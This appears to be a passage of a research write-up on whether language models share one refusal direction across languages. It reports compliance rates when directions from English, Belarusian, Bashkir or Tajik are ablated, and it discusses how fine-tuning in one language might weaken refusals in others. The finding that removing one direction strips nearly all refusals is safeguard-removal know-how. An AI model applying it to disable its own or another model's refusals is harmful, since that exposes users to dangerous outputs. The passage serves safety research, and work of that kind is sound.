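If models use the same refusal direction in every language, training that disturbs it in one language should weaken refusals in the others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that a direction calculated from one language in which a model reliably refuses also works in others. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested this claim on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again without further training. The table shows harmful compliance rates, in percent, after removing a direction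 calculated from each language.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing the English or Belarusian direction eliminated nearly all refusals in both languages, so the model seems to rely on much the same mechanism to refuse in each. The Bashkir and Tajik results are harder to interpret because the model already complied with most requests in those languages. Adding the English direction is a better test there because compliance was high enough to fall substantially. It fell to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, compared with 1% in Belarusian.

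Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusals in any of the languages. This seems too strong for Tajik. In the table, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, far more than chance would explain. Some of the shared mechanism therefore seems to be present even in Tajik, where the model refuses only 8% of harmful requests.

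The results also depend on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova calculated the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction matched the English one better at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at around layers 20 to 25. A measurement at one layer can therefore miss a signal that is stronger elsewhere, which is a further reason for caution about Hawkins and colleagues' analysis, since it used a single layer. Ivanova's study is also limited because it used one model and its prompts were machine translations, checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages themselves.

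The study suggests that training a model on Belarusian carries different risks from training it on Tajik. Belarusian refusals depend on a direction that also works in English, so training on either language could weaken refusals in both. In Tajik, the model already refuses very little, so training has little refusal to weaken. Learning Tajik might even improve safety in that language if it connects harmful Tajik requests to the mechanism that already works in English. Recalculating the directions after training would show whether that connection forms.

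*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the weights responsible for safety are partly shared across languages. This favours common drift as an explanation, because training in any language, including English, could disturb those shared weights and weaken refusals in many languages at once. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) adds support by identifying a small set of neurons involved in refusals across languages. Suppressing them reduced safety in several less-resourced languages together.

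### A possible language-specific route

Partial sharing makes a language-specific effect possible, most plausibly in the later layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model that appears to detect harm in its middle layers, where information about the prompt's language is weakest. A simple classifier could identify the language from the hidden states 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18. The change that accompanies refusal grows towards the later layers and is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A model could therefore detect harm in much the same way in every language but refuse more reliably in some languages than in others.

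In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for a closer connection between safety and language. They broke the hidden states of three chat models into many simpler features, then picked out those that best predicted harmful answers, safe answers or the language of the prompt. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety features pointed in directions similar to the language features, but in Gemma-2-9B the two sets were largely separate. Changing the safety features sometimes also changed the language of the answer, so the overlap can affect what a model writes.

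Training a model to write Hindi presumably changes the features that represent Hindi. If safety features lie close to them, the training could alter refusals in a way that English training would not. If this happens, the language-specific effects should be larger in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma.

The nine-language experiment weakly supports this prediction. With the gentler LoRA setting, the language-specific effects on English requests were clearly larger in Llama-3.2-1B than in Gemma-3-1B, but most of that difference disappeared with the stronger setting. The models are also smaller than those Upadhyaya and Sikdar examined, and the Gemma models come from different generations.

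A proper test would measure the overlap between safety features and Hindi features in a starting model, train copies on English and Hindi versions of the same data, and then check which safety features changed in each copy. If the Hindi copy changed mainly in the safety features closest to the Hindi ones, and restoring those safety features brought its refusals back, that would be good evidence that learning Hindi caused the loss of refusals.
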